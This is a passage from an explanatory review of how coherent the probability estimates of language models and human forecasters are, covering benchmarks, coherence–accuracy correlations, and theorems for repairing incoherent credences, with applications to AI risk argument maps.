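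In one type of item, three sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and a table gives the number of each source's past reports that proved correct. One source, the Vigoum Gazette, reports that the plant will stay open. The prompt does not state whether the Gazette is careful, so the model has to infer it. The correct probabilities are 25.8% that the Gazette is careful, 11.4% that the plant will close if it is, and 37.4% that the plant will close if it is not. The law of total probability then requires

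P(closes) = 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash compared the model's direct answer with the answer calculated from the model's own estimates for the parts, so a model could be wrong about the Gazette and still pass.

In the most demanding items, the target claim is true only if several smaller claims are all true. In one example, the claim is that a publisher has its headquarters in a certain building, that it publishes a certain author, and that the author's books cover subjects such as the Cold War. Several sources of uncertain reliability report on the separate parts. These items resemble small argument maps, in which a conclusion depends on several premises and each premise has its own evidence.

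Potash wrote two versions of most types of item, one that states every probability and one that uses only verbal descriptions, such as "usually". The table gives the average residual between the direct and calculated answers in log-odds, where 0.8 is the difference between 50% and 69%. The last column gives the number of tokens, the word fragments that models write in.

| Model | All items | Machine fault, verbal | Several claims, numbers given | Several claims, verbal | Reasoning tokens per answer |
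|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were coherent to within two percentage points on average. Every model almost always passed the elementary checks. The probabilities of the possible causes typically added up to within 0.02 of 1, and average residuals on the simpler items with stated numbers were no higher than 0.055. Six of the seven models stayed at 0.11 or below on the verbal machine faults, so verbal evidence alone was not the main obstacle. For most models, the large residuals appeared when the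 answer depended on several claims. Gemini 3.8 Flash's residual rose from 0.08 on the verbal machine faults to 0.64 on the verbal items with several claims.

On a different type of item, a model can get every part right and still combine the parts wrongly. In one example, a factory tested 300 batteries from an older and a newer production line, and its technicians decided which to charge slowly. Models were asked for the probability that a randomly chosen battery would keep its capacity if it were charged slowly, whichever line it came from. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 67.35%, which is the share that kept their capacity among the batteries the technicians chose to charge slowly. Its separate answers about each production line were all correct and implied 60.5%. GLM 5.3 made the same mistake about fast charging. These mistakes were isolated, and the models otherwise did very well on this type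 of item.

The models erred in different directions. When several claims all had to be true, Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers tended to be higher than its estimates for the individual claims implied, the same direction as the conjunction fallacy in people, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's tended to be lower. An adjustment that corrected one model's estimate of a long argument would therefore make the other's worse.

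The models that reasoned longest were not the most coherent, as the table shows. That comparison mixes models from different companies and with different settings, so Potash also compared three wordings of the same question within each model. The wording that led a model to reason longest made its answers neither more nor less coherent.

Reasoning does seem to help a model carry out a calculation it has recognised. Filbry and colleagues found that models without reasoning generally broke Bayes' rule, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. Modern reasoning models could calculate the correct probabilities exactly in an invented scientific world whose rules determined the answer. Potash's results suggest that more reasoning does not make a model's answers to separate questions agree, but his sample was small. It had 95 shared items, and only some of them were asked in three wordings.

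### Conjunctions and ladders of evidence

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) reports sharply different results from two tests of five models. One of them, the conjunction test, checks whether a model gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never did so in English, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 5% of cases, and Mistral Large in 10%. The test has only ten sets of questions, so those percentages represent very few errors.

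The other test uses ladders of evidence. Each ladder describes the same situation in four versions, with evidence pointing more strongly in one direction each time, and the probability should move in that direction at every step. For example, a student's chance of passing an exam should not fall when the description gives the student more practice. In English, the five models' probabilities moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of steps. In Japanese, Gemini Flash 3's probabilities moved the wrong way in 47% of steps, barely better than the roughly 50% expected from random answers.

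Only the conjunction rule is a probability axiom, though Cho and Koshiyama call both tests axioms. The axioms do not determine whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, so a coherent reader could think that a student who practises a lot must be struggling. But few readers would disagree with a quarter or more of such steps, so the results probably show a real weakness in how models weigh evidence.

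That weakness matters when a model fills in a Bayesian network, as in AMTAIR. A claim with three supporting causes needs eight conditional probabilities. If the model sometimes moves its estimates the wrong way as evidence accumulates, adding a supporting cause may make the claim less likely in the finished table. A coherence check would not detect this, because any completed network passes it.

### How small errors add up

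Even negation remains difficult when a model has to judge a situation for itself. In the main part of *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama describe 60 everyday situations, such as a shop starting to sell clothes online, without giving statistics. They ask separately for the chance of success and the chance of failure. For 14 of 16 models, the two answers added up to more than 100% on average, exceeding it by 10 points for GPT-5.4 and 16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The other two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged less than 100%. When the description stated the relevant probability, every model reported it and the discrepancy disappeared.

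Cho and Koshiyama interpret a sum above 100% as optimism and a sum below it as pessimism, but the sum alone cannot show either, because it is the same whether the estimate for success or for failure is inflated. GPT-5.4-mini gave averages of about 57% for success and 56% for failure, which looks more like a tendency to give high numbers than optimism. Cho and Koshiyama recognise this pattern but still list the model as optimistic.

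Forecasting real events is harder still. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 with access to news searches on questions released between May and July 2026. They generated related questions for each one and had the model research them all separately. The probabilities for a question and its negation should add up to 1, but their squared error averaged 0.047, equivalent to missing that total by about 22 percentage points. For lists of three or more options of which exactly one must occur, the squared error averaged 0.22, equivalent to a miss of about 47 points. Different searches may have found different evidence for each question, in which case the answers would be inconsistent even if the model weighed the evidence sensibly.

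These results limit what can be concluded from the good scores on elementary rules. A model may satisfy a rule when the prompt contains all the evidence, as in Potash's items, but break it when each question leads it to use different sources or requires it to guess a starting figure. The premises of an AI risk argument pose this harder kind of question, because there is no record of how often power-seeking systems escape human control.

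The errors also grow when there are more answers to combine. Li and colleagues found this in Jev when it estimated the probability that each of three labels was correct. Exactly one label is correct, so the three probabilities must add up to 1 and average 0.333, but Jev's averaged 0.380. The excess of 0.047 is easy to overlook in a single answer, but over three labels it brings the total to 1.14. The total exceeded 1 on 159 of the 160 items.

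Errors multiply along a chain of premises, as in the multiple-stage fallacy. A direct estimate of the conclusion is a separate judgment with its own error, so it could easily differ from the product of the premises' probabilities even if the model estimated each premise reasonably well.

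## Whether coherent forecasters are more accurate

Coherent forecasts can still be inaccurate, but if two of a forecaster's probabilities contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. Researchers have therefore looked for a link between coherence and accuracy on questions whose answers are already known.

### Comparing models with one another

Paleka and colleagues compared the size of each forecaster's violations with its Brier score. In the table, a positive correlation means forecasters with larger violations were less accurate. The rows use the logarithmic profit except where marked. The last row replaces violations with errors on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

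| Check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Cond | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CondCond | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| AndOr | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| All ten together, frequentist measure | 0.85 | 0.66 |
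| Errors on MMLU | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The two conditional checks had the highest correlations on both sets of questions, possibly because they are harder to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks but fails Cond, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. CondCond, which has the same form as a chain of premises on an argument map, gave nearly the same correlation on both sets. On the news questions, forecasters that did worse on negation were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

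These correlations are imprecise because Paleka and colleagues had only 12 to 14 forecasters on each set, and several were the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning. Even with 12 independent forecasters, chance alone would produce a correlation above 0.58 or below -0.58 about one time in 20. The highest of the 40 correlations they calculated for single checks is probably also partly due to chance.

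Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean identical rankings) between coherence and accuracy across their 15 models. The models barely differed in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence but only 32 in accuracy.

Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that some of the models had training data from after the dates in the test, which could have inflated that correlation. A model that had memorised the stock returns would give a probability of 1 to everything that happened and 0 to everything else, so it would be both perfectly accurate and perfectly coherent.

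Incoherence also raises the Brier score directly. Moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent set lowers the total squared error by at least the square of the distance moved, whichever events occur. Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent model, had an average arbitrage profit of 0.199. Squaring that and dividing by the 14 events gives 0.0028, so incoherence adds at least that much to its Brier score. This is about a seventh of the gap between the most and least accurate models.

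### Comparing answers from the same model

Potash's test avoids comparing strong models with weak ones, because it asks whether each model's most incoherent answers are also its least accurate. Some connection is mathematically unavoidable. Let d be the log-odds of the direct answer, c the log-odds of the value computed from the parts, and t the log-odds of the correct answer. Then

d − c = (d − t) − (c − t), so |d − c| ≤ |d − t| + |c − t|.

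The left side is the size of the residual, and the right side is the sum of the two errors. If the residual is 1, at least one of the two estimates must be off by 0.5 or more. A residual of zero doesn't guarantee that either estimate is accurate, because both could be off by the same amount.

In all seven models, larger residuals went with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations from 0.40 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 0.62 for GPT-6.1 Sol. But the rank correlation would be about 0.37 even if the two errors were independent, normally distributed and equally large on average for every item. Only three of the seven correlations were clearly above that rough benchmark. Difficult items could explain some of the remaining correlation, since they can make a model both less accurate and less coherent.

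A large residual is still a useful warning. When Grok 4.7's residual was at most 0.1, its direct answers were off by 0.24 on average, compared with 1.15 when the residual was above 0.5. But the residual does not show which number to change. On items with residuals above 0.5, the computed value was closer to the truth than the direct answer 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5. Across all items, Potash found that the computed value was closer 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model. These results therefore give no general reason to trust the product of a conclusion's premises over a direct estimate of the conclusion when the two disagree.

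### FutureSearch's test of plausibility

Simple checks may no longer distinguish between the strongest models. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models did very well on two of them. One tests whether probabilities add up correctly when exactly one outcome can occur, and the other tests whether an outcome gets at least as much probability as any outcome that implies it. The forecasting company FutureSearch also finds that leading models rarely break such rules outright, although GPT-5.1 broke them badly when it researched each question separately.

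FutureSearch therefore looks for probabilities that are coherent but implausible together. Suppose a model gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. Austria is one of those countries, and 7% is less than 8%, so the numbers are coherent. But they imply that if Russia invades any such country, there is an 87.5% chance (7/8) that it will invade Austria. A sensible correction would raise the 8% a little and lower the 7% a lot.

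*The best forecasters agree with themselves* describes how FutureSearch used this idea in 2026 to compare nine forecasting agents, which are language models that research each question before answering. The agents answered 1,430 yes-or-no questions about events that had already happened, using a copy of the web saved before the outcomes. Another model then reviewed each agent's forecasts in date order and revised related forecasts that did not fit together. FutureSearch measured inconsistency by how far the reviewer moved the forecasts, in percentage points per question.

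Across the nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. The most accurate agent, built on Claude Opus 5, needed the least revision, at 0.96 points per question, and the least accurate, built on Claude Sonnet 5, needed the most, at 2.04 points. Consistency separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents with statistical confidence, while Brier scores separated 22. FutureSearch considers Opus 5's result more provisional than the others because its training data ran until May 2026, close to the dates of the questions, though tests found no sign that the data contained the answers.

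The revisions also improved the Brier scores of all nine agents, but only slightly. The four statistically significant gains ranged from 0.0017 to 0.0031, and the other five from 0.0003 to 0.0014. The average gain was 0.0048 among only the forecasts that the reviewer changed. The agents that needed the most revision generally gained the most.

FutureSearch was testing its own product, so an independent replication would be more convincing. The company announces in *The shared world model behind every forecast* that every forecast its users run now draws on this kind of modelling.

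The reviewer also uses knowledge about the world, not just the probability axioms. It objects to the Austrian forecast because Russia is unlikely to invade Austria, and it could have objected to the 7% without seeing the 8%. A well-informed reviewer would tend to move inaccurate forecasts further than accurate ones even if it saw each one alone. The correlation of 0.85 may therefore partly measure how closely each agent agrees with another good forecaster. FutureSearch could test this by having the reviewer revise each forecast without seeing the related ones, but it reports no such comparison.

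### Forecasts that fit the forecaster's own arguments

Argument maps can also be used to test whether a forecast agrees with the reasons the forecaster accepts. Irwin, Rago and Toni (2022), in *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks*, proposed a system that blocks forecasts that conflict with the forecaster's own votes on the arguments. Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025), in *Argumentatively Coherent Judgmental Forecasting*, developed a more flexible rule and tested it on people and language models.

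In their system, forecasters see a claim about the future with arguments for and against it. They vote on the arguments and give the claim a probability. Rejecting an argument for the claim counts as an argument against it, and vice versa. In the simplest maps, where every argument bears directly on the claim, n arguments on one side have a combined force of 1 − 0.5ⁿ. The claim's strength is then

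0.5 + 0.5 × (force for − force against).

Suppose a forecaster accepts the only objection to a claim and rejects the only argument in its favour. Both votes count against the claim, with a combined force of 0.75, so its strength is 0.125. Under the rule, a forecaster is coherent if they give a probability below some threshold when the strength is below 0.5, and above that threshold when the strength is above 0.5. The threshold can be 50% or an outside estimate of how likely the event is. With a threshold of 50%, this forecaster would be incoherent if they gave the claim a probability of 85%.

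The probability axioms contain no such rule, since an objection can be true without ruling out the claim.

Gorur and colleagues first tried the rule on 169 visitors to a London science festival in June 2024. They forecast whether England would win that summer's European football championship, whether Labour would win a majority at the British general election, and whether Nvidia would become the world's most profitable company by the end of September. The outside estimates came from betting markets and the forecasting site Metaculus. The table shows the average forecasts, with the number of people in brackets.

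| Question | Outside estimate | Everyone | Coherent, threshold 50% | Coherent, threshold at outside estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 20% | 38.1% (83) | 39.0% (31) | 34.9% (27) |
| Labour | 95% | 60.7% (54) | 61.4% (25) | 63.3% (6) |
| Nvidia | 80% | 59.8% (38) | 65.1% (20) | 77.0% (6) |

Removing incoherent forecasters moved the average closer to the outside estimate in five of six cases. This is weak evidence that the rule improves accuracy, because the averages were compared with other forecasts instead of outcomes, and two of the filtered groups had only six people. The filter in the last column also used the same outside estimate that the average was compared with.

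The second experiment did check predictions against outcomes. Gorur and colleagues turned 595 questions from the website Good Judgment Open into 2,923 claims, one for each possible answer. Four small language models predicted whether each claim was true, wrote arguments for and against it, and scored those arguments. The table shows how often the predictions were right, before and after removing those that didn't fit the model's own arguments.

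| Model | All claims | Coherent, one argument per side | Coherent, several arguments per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 80% | 81% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 75% | 78% | 75% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 82% | 79% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 80% | 73% |

Accuracy rose in seven of the eight comparisons, but the filter removed between 22% and 56% of the claims, and the remaining ones may have been easier. If each question had exactly one right answer, only about a fifth of the claims were true, so a forecaster who rejected every claim would have been right about 80% of the time. None of the models beat that before filtering, and the best reached 82% afterwards. Filtering may have raised accuracy partly by keeping claims that the models confidently and correctly rejected. These models are also far weaker than those of 2026.

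In the third experiment, people recruited online read small debates in which a fictional forecaster, Alex, had voted on the arguments and made a prediction. They said whether they agreed with the prediction. Only 46 of the 100 participants passed all the attention checks. The 46 accepted 76 of the 128 predictions that the rule classed as incoherent and rejected 12 of the 56 that it classed as coherent. Their judgments matched the rule's classification 52% of the time, and somewhat more often when the debates were more complicated.

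Gorur and colleagues conclude that people are not naturally coherent and that forecasting systems should filter out their incoherent opinions. But the problem could be their rule for judging coherence, which gives every argument the same initial weight. A reader may reasonably think that one strong argument outweighs two weak ones.

### Giving coherent people more weight

Early studies of people mostly found only weak links between coherence and accuracy, according to a review in *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017). Results were better when researchers used coherence to weight each person's contribution to a group forecast. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011) tested this on nearly half a million probability estimates about the 2008 American presidential election from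 around 16,000 people. Weighting people by measures of their likely credibility gave significantly more accurate forecasts than weighting everyone equally. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) reported improvements of up to 30% over a simple average.

Collins, Mandel and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed the data from Karvetski and colleagues to find out why the method works. In those experiments, 58 psychology students judged related statements on 60 topics. For example, they gave probabilities that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. Suppose a student answers 0.8, 0.3 and 0.8. The first two should add up to the third but exceed it by 0.3, and the nearest coherent answers are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9, at a distance of 0.17. One of the weighting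 formulas that Collins and colleagues tested is

weight = e^(−β × distance),

where β sets how heavily to penalise incoherence. With β at 10, this student would count for 0.18 as much as a coherent one.

Weighting students by their coherence on the topic in question reduced the average error by up to 21.4%. It worked better when dozens of other questions separated the related statements than when the statements came one after another. Students who knew that Armstrong was first gave coherent answers either way. Students who were guessing could easily make their answers add up when they saw the statements together, but seldom managed it when the statements were far apart. Coherence was useful here as a sign of knowledge, and an argument map that shows all the premises on one screen would likewise make it easier to fake.

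Coherence on other topics was a much poorer guide to accuracy. Weighting students by it helped a little when the related statements were far apart and hardly at all when they were together. Being coherent about the moon landing suggests that a student knows about that subject, but it is only weak evidence that the student knows about others.

Collins and colleagues also reanalysed a task in which 2,858 people received some probabilities about two species of turtle and had to work out the rest. Weighting answers by coherence reduced the average error by up to 38%. Coherence led directly to accuracy here, because anyone who applied Bayes' theorem correctly got the right answer. But the method sometimes did worse with larger groups, because they were more likely to include one of the four people who had answered 50% to everything. Those answers were coherent, so they received a high weight.

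AI risk estimates do not closely resemble either task. Some students knew the answer about Armstrong, but nobody knows whether an AI catastrophe will happen, and the available evidence does not determine its probability as the turtle data did. This kind of weighting would treat both someone certain of catastrophe and someone certain of survival as experts.

### The effect of general ability

More capable forecasters may simply be better at both probabilistic reasoning and prediction. Superforecasters matched or outperformed other forecasters and undergraduates on tests of coherence such as Bayesian reasoning problems, but Mellers and colleagues note that the superforecasters were also more intelligent than the average forecaster. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy in a geopolitical forecasting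 tournament.

Some evidence suggests that coherence helps predict accuracy beyond what general ability does. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, developed a questionnaire on probability rules, such as those for "and" and for negation. In three tournaments, scores on it predicted accuracy better than any other personal characteristic they measured. However, the questionnaire tests whether people understand the rules, so someone could score well and still give contradictory forecasts.

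For language models, MMLU errors offer a rough comparison. Violations across all ten of Paleka and colleagues' checks correlated more strongly with forecasting errors than MMLU errors did, although with the logarithmic profit the difference was small (0.62 against 0.55 on website questions and 0.49 against 0.38 on news questions). Paleka and colleagues accept that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. A better test would compare models of equal general ability, or make one model more coherent and see whether its accuracy improves. Paleka and colleagues tried the second approach on GPT-4o mini and found no reliable improvement.

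### From next month to 2070

None of these studies tested the accuracy of long-range forecasts. Paleka and colleagues used questions that resolved within a few months, and FutureSearch's questions resolved within weeks or months. Both suggest that consistency could also help judge long-range forecasts. FutureSearch calls it "the best signal available today" for choosing agents to forecast events too distant to score. Andrews and Sarkar showed that coherence can be measured in forecasts up to ten years ahead, but their study doesn't show whether the more coherent forecasts will be more accurate.

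FutureSearch argues that a set of forecasts can be consistent but wrong only if many individually reasonable forecasts are wrong in a coordinated way, which it thinks is unlikely. That may be true of a thousand questions about different events next month, but it is less convincing for AI, where one mistaken assumption can shift every forecast in the same direction. Anyone who expects AI to advance slowly, as the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did, will tend to underestimate every measure of its progress without contradicting themselves.

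The Brier score, the usual measure of accuracy, is also barely affected by the differences between forecasts that matter for catastrophic risks. If the true probability of an event is 5%, a forecaster who says 0.1% will have an expected Brier score only 0.0024 worse than one who says 5%, which is no larger than some of the gains from FutureSearch's revisions. A forecaster could do very well in any of these studies while underestimating the probability of unlikely events by a factor of 50.

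Coherence is even less helpful for choosing between particular published estimates. Soares's two totals for Carlsmith's argument pass a strict coherence test that Carlsmith's own totals narrowly fail, but that is no reason to think Soares's are more accurate.

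## Repairing incoherent credences

An estimator whose credences fail a coherence test can change them until they pass. A theorem guarantees that at least one such repair improves the total score for all the statements, whatever happens. The guarantee therefore applies even to forecasts about 2070, but it doesn't cover the score for the argument map's conclusion alone.

### The dominance theorem

One set of credences dominates another if it gets a better score however things turn out. De Finetti showed that when the score is squared error, every incoherent set is dominated by some coherent set, and no coherent set is dominated. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves the same for every continuous proper scoring rule. A rule is proper if people expect their best score when they state their actual credences. Someone with a credence of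 0.6 expects a squared error of 0.24 from saying 0.6 and 0.2425 from saying 0.65. Absolute error is not proper, because the same person expects an error of 0.48 from saying 0.6 and 0.47 from saying 0.65.

Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.5 to a statement and 0.6 to its negation. Projection replaces these credences with the nearest coherent set, 0.45 and 0.55. The table gives the squared errors before and after.

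| | Statement true: before | After | Statement false: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in the statement | 0.2500 | 0.3025 | 0.2500 | 0.2025 |
| Credence in its negation | 0.3600 | 0.3025 | 0.1600 | 0.2025 |
| Total | 0.6100 | 0.6050 | 0.4100 | 0.4050 |

The total squared error falls by 0.005 whichever outcome occurs. If the credence in the statement is plotted on one axis and the credence in its negation on the other, the coherent pairs form a straight line between the two possible outcomes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The shortest segment from (0.5, 0.6) to this line meets it at a right angle at (0.45, 0.55). By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the original pair to either outcome is the squared distance to the line plus the squared distance from there to the outcome. Projection removes the first part, which is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. On a larger map, the coherent sets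 fill a region with flat sides. The lines from the nearest point to the original credences and to the outcome then form an angle of at least 90 degrees, so the improvement is at least the square of the distance moved.

The scoring rule has to be proper for this to work. Under absolute error, 0.45 and 0.55 only tie with 0.5 and 0.6, and no coherent pair scores better than 0.5 and 0.6 in both outcomes. Different proper rules give slightly different repairs. Under the logarithmic score, the best repair is about 0.449 and 0.551, which improves the total by 0.0102 whatever happens. This equals the logarithmic profit that Paleka and colleagues use to measure violations, so their measure is also the largest improvement in logarithmic score that any repair can guarantee.

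Few repairs guarantee an improvement. In the example, a coherent pair has a lower total squared error than the original, whether the statement is true or false, only if its credence in the statement is between about 0.448 and 0.453. Lowering only the 0.6, to 0.5, gives a total of 0.5, which is better than the original 0.61 if the statement is true but worse than the original 0.41 if it is false. A repair that changes only one number can never guarantee an improvement, because it moves that number closer to one outcome and further from the other. The easiest fix for Carlsmith's two totals, raising one credence from 20% to 23%, is a repair of this kind.

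### The total and the conclusion

The table also shows that projection makes the credence in the statement itself less accurate if the statement is true. Similarly, no repair can guarantee a better score for the conclusion of an argument map, because any change to the conclusion's credence moves it away from one of the two possible outcomes. The guarantee of a better total score holds only because gains on some statements outweigh losses on others.

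In the earlier example, a valid argument has five premises at 0.9 and a conclusion at 0.3, although Adams's bound requires the conclusion to be at least 0.5. Projection divides the gap of 0.2 equally among the six statements, lowering each premise to 0.867 and raising the conclusion to 0.333. The total squared error falls by at least 0.0067 in every case. But if the conclusion is false, its squared error rises from 0.09 to 0.111. A reader who uses the map to learn about the conclusion then gets a less accurate credence, even though the map's total score improves.

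Giving the conclusion more weight does not help. The theorem still holds for scores that count some statements more than others, which *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) allows because some statements are more important to know. But the extra weight keeps the conclusion's credence close to its original value, whether or not that value was any good. If the conclusion counts ten times as much as each premise, projection lowers each premise by 0.039 and raises the conclusion by only 0.004.

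Most AI risk maps use conditional credences, which the theorem of Predd and colleagues does not cover. Paleka and colleagues derive a similar repair for a chain of two premises, using the logarithmic score and counting the conditional credence only if its condition is true. Suppose someone gives 0.5 to the first premise, 0.5 to the second given the first, and a direct estimate of 0.4 that both are true. These credences are incoherent because the first two multiply to 0.25. The repair raises the first two to 0.547 and 0.586 and lowers the direct estimate to 0.320. The total score improves by 0.026 whichever premises are true, but the direct estimate becomes less accurate if both are true.

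The repaired conclusion, 0.320, is halfway between the product and the direct estimate in log-odds, as it would be for a chain of any length. This kind of repair therefore gives a direct estimate the same weight as the product of six premises, even if the estimator thought hard about the premises and guessed the total.

### Which moves towards coherence help

People can rarely make all their credences coherent, so it matters whether partial repairs also help. De Bona and Staffel's *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017) shows that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. One is to move the credences in a straight line towards the nearest coherent set, measured by the distance that matches the scoring rule. Under squared error, every step along that line lowers both the incoherence and the total error, whichever claims turn out to be true. For the pair 0.5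 and 0.6, going halfway gives 0.475 and 0.575, which lowers the total error by 0.00375, three-quarters of the full improvement. Staffel's later work adds that some of these moves also reduce the losses a bettor can guarantee against the person who holds the credences.

Other ways of reducing incoherence are not guaranteed to improve accuracy. For example, changing credences of 0.5 in a statement and 0.6 in its negation to 0.4 and 0.62 reduces the excess over 1 from 0.1 to 0.02. But if the statement is true, the total squared error rises from 0.61 to 0.74.

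A guaranteed improvement may also be smaller than one based on the evidence. In Konek's example, Joshua knows that his coin has a 20% chance of landing heads. The table compares the total squared error of two ways of repairing his credences.

| Credences in heads and tails | If heads | If tails | Average, given the coin's chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2 (original) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
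| 0.5 and 0.5 (nearest coherent pair) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 (matches the evidence) | 1.28 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Projection is certain to improve Joshua's score. Following the evidence improves it much more on average, but makes it worse one time in five. The philosopher Jim Joyce, whom Konek quotes, concludes that a dominated set of credences is faulty, but that its owner need not adopt a set that dominates it. Joyce offers the comparison that Churchill, in northern Manitoba, has better weather in every season than Vostok, in Antarctica, but this is no reason to move to Churchill.

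### A failed check does not identify the wrong number

Joshua knows which of his two numbers to change because he knows the coin's chances. Someone who has only the numbers can't tell which one to change. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second result implies the first, so at least one number is wrong. Projection sets both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, this moves both numbers closer to the truth. If they are 40% and 30%, the first number was already right and projection makes it wrong.

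A single person who gave the superforecasters' median answers about Carlsmith's argument would face a similar choice, because the overall probability of 1% conflicts with premise probabilities that multiply to 0.2%. That person could either lower the overall figure to 0.2% or keep it at 1% and raise the disempowerment premise from 5% to about 24%. Raising any other premise alone would not work, because its probability would have to exceed 100%.

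The first repair makes the risk a fifth as large and implies that humanity almost always recovers once AI systems have caused a trillion dollars of damage. The second leaves the risk unchanged and implies that humanity fails to recover about a quarter of the time. Both repairs pass the test, so passing it doesn't show which is right, and the difference matters to anyone deciding how much to spend on preparing for such an emergency.

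Software could avoid the choice by applying the logarithmic repair to all seven numbers. The overall figure would become 0.46%, the disempowerment premise would rise from 5% to 7%, and the last premise would rise from 40% to 59%. The last premise is largely philosophical, but the repair changes it by 19 points without any argument about what makes the future valuable. The change is this large because the premise is scored only if the first five come true, so it rarely counts and changing it has little effect on the score.

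Different distances can also give very different repairs when probabilities are small. One of Good Judgment's reviewers gave an overall probability of 5% and premises that multiply to 0.007%. If we treat these as two credences in the same event, projection under squared error gives their average, 2.5%, while projection under the logarithmic score gives 0.19%. The first estimate is 13 times the second, although each is guaranteed to score better than the original credences under its own scoring rule.

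### ArbitrageForecaster

The theorem compares finished sets of numbers and doesn't cover changes to the method that produces them. *Accuracy and Coherence*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes a possible trade-off in which, past some point, changes that make a person's reasoning more accurate often make the results less coherent.

Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, a forecasting program that includes a repair step, and ran it on GPT-4o mini. For each question, the program writes one or more related questions, such as the negation. It asks the model the original and related questions separately, repairs the answers under the logarithmic score, and returns the repaired answer to the original question. It can then repeat the process, starting from the repaired answers.

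Even then, the forecaster may still be incoherent. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program combines the first two numbers to answer the original question, giving about 0.55, and the last two to answer the first paraphrase, giving about 0.65. These answers still disagree because the program paired each question with a different paraphrase. Repeating the process brings them closer together, but the number of calls to the model grows quickly. Paleka and colleagues estimated that using all ten checks with four levels of repetition would cost about $2,500 per question, so they tried only three of the checks.

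The table gives the results on news questions after four rounds. The first four rows show the average logarithmic profit from violations.

| | No repair | Negation | Paraphrase | Negation and paraphrase | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation check | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase check | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| CondCond check | 0.084 | 0.136 | 0.079 | 0.115 | 0.044 |
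| All ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

The forecaster became more consistent on whichever check the program used for its repairs, but Paleka and colleagues found no reliable improvement on other checks or in accuracy. Repairing negations worsened the Brier score and made violations of CondCond, the check that most resembles a chain of premises, about 60% larger.

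That worse score is compatible with the dominance theorem, which covers the combined score for a question and its negation. The Brier score in the table counts only the original question. If a model answers negated questions less accurately, repair moves its better answer towards its worse one. GPT-5.1, a newer model, also did worse on negations in the later experiment by Yuan and colleagues, with a Brier score of 0.152 on original questions and 0.176 on their negations. A forecaster with coherent answers would get the same score on both.

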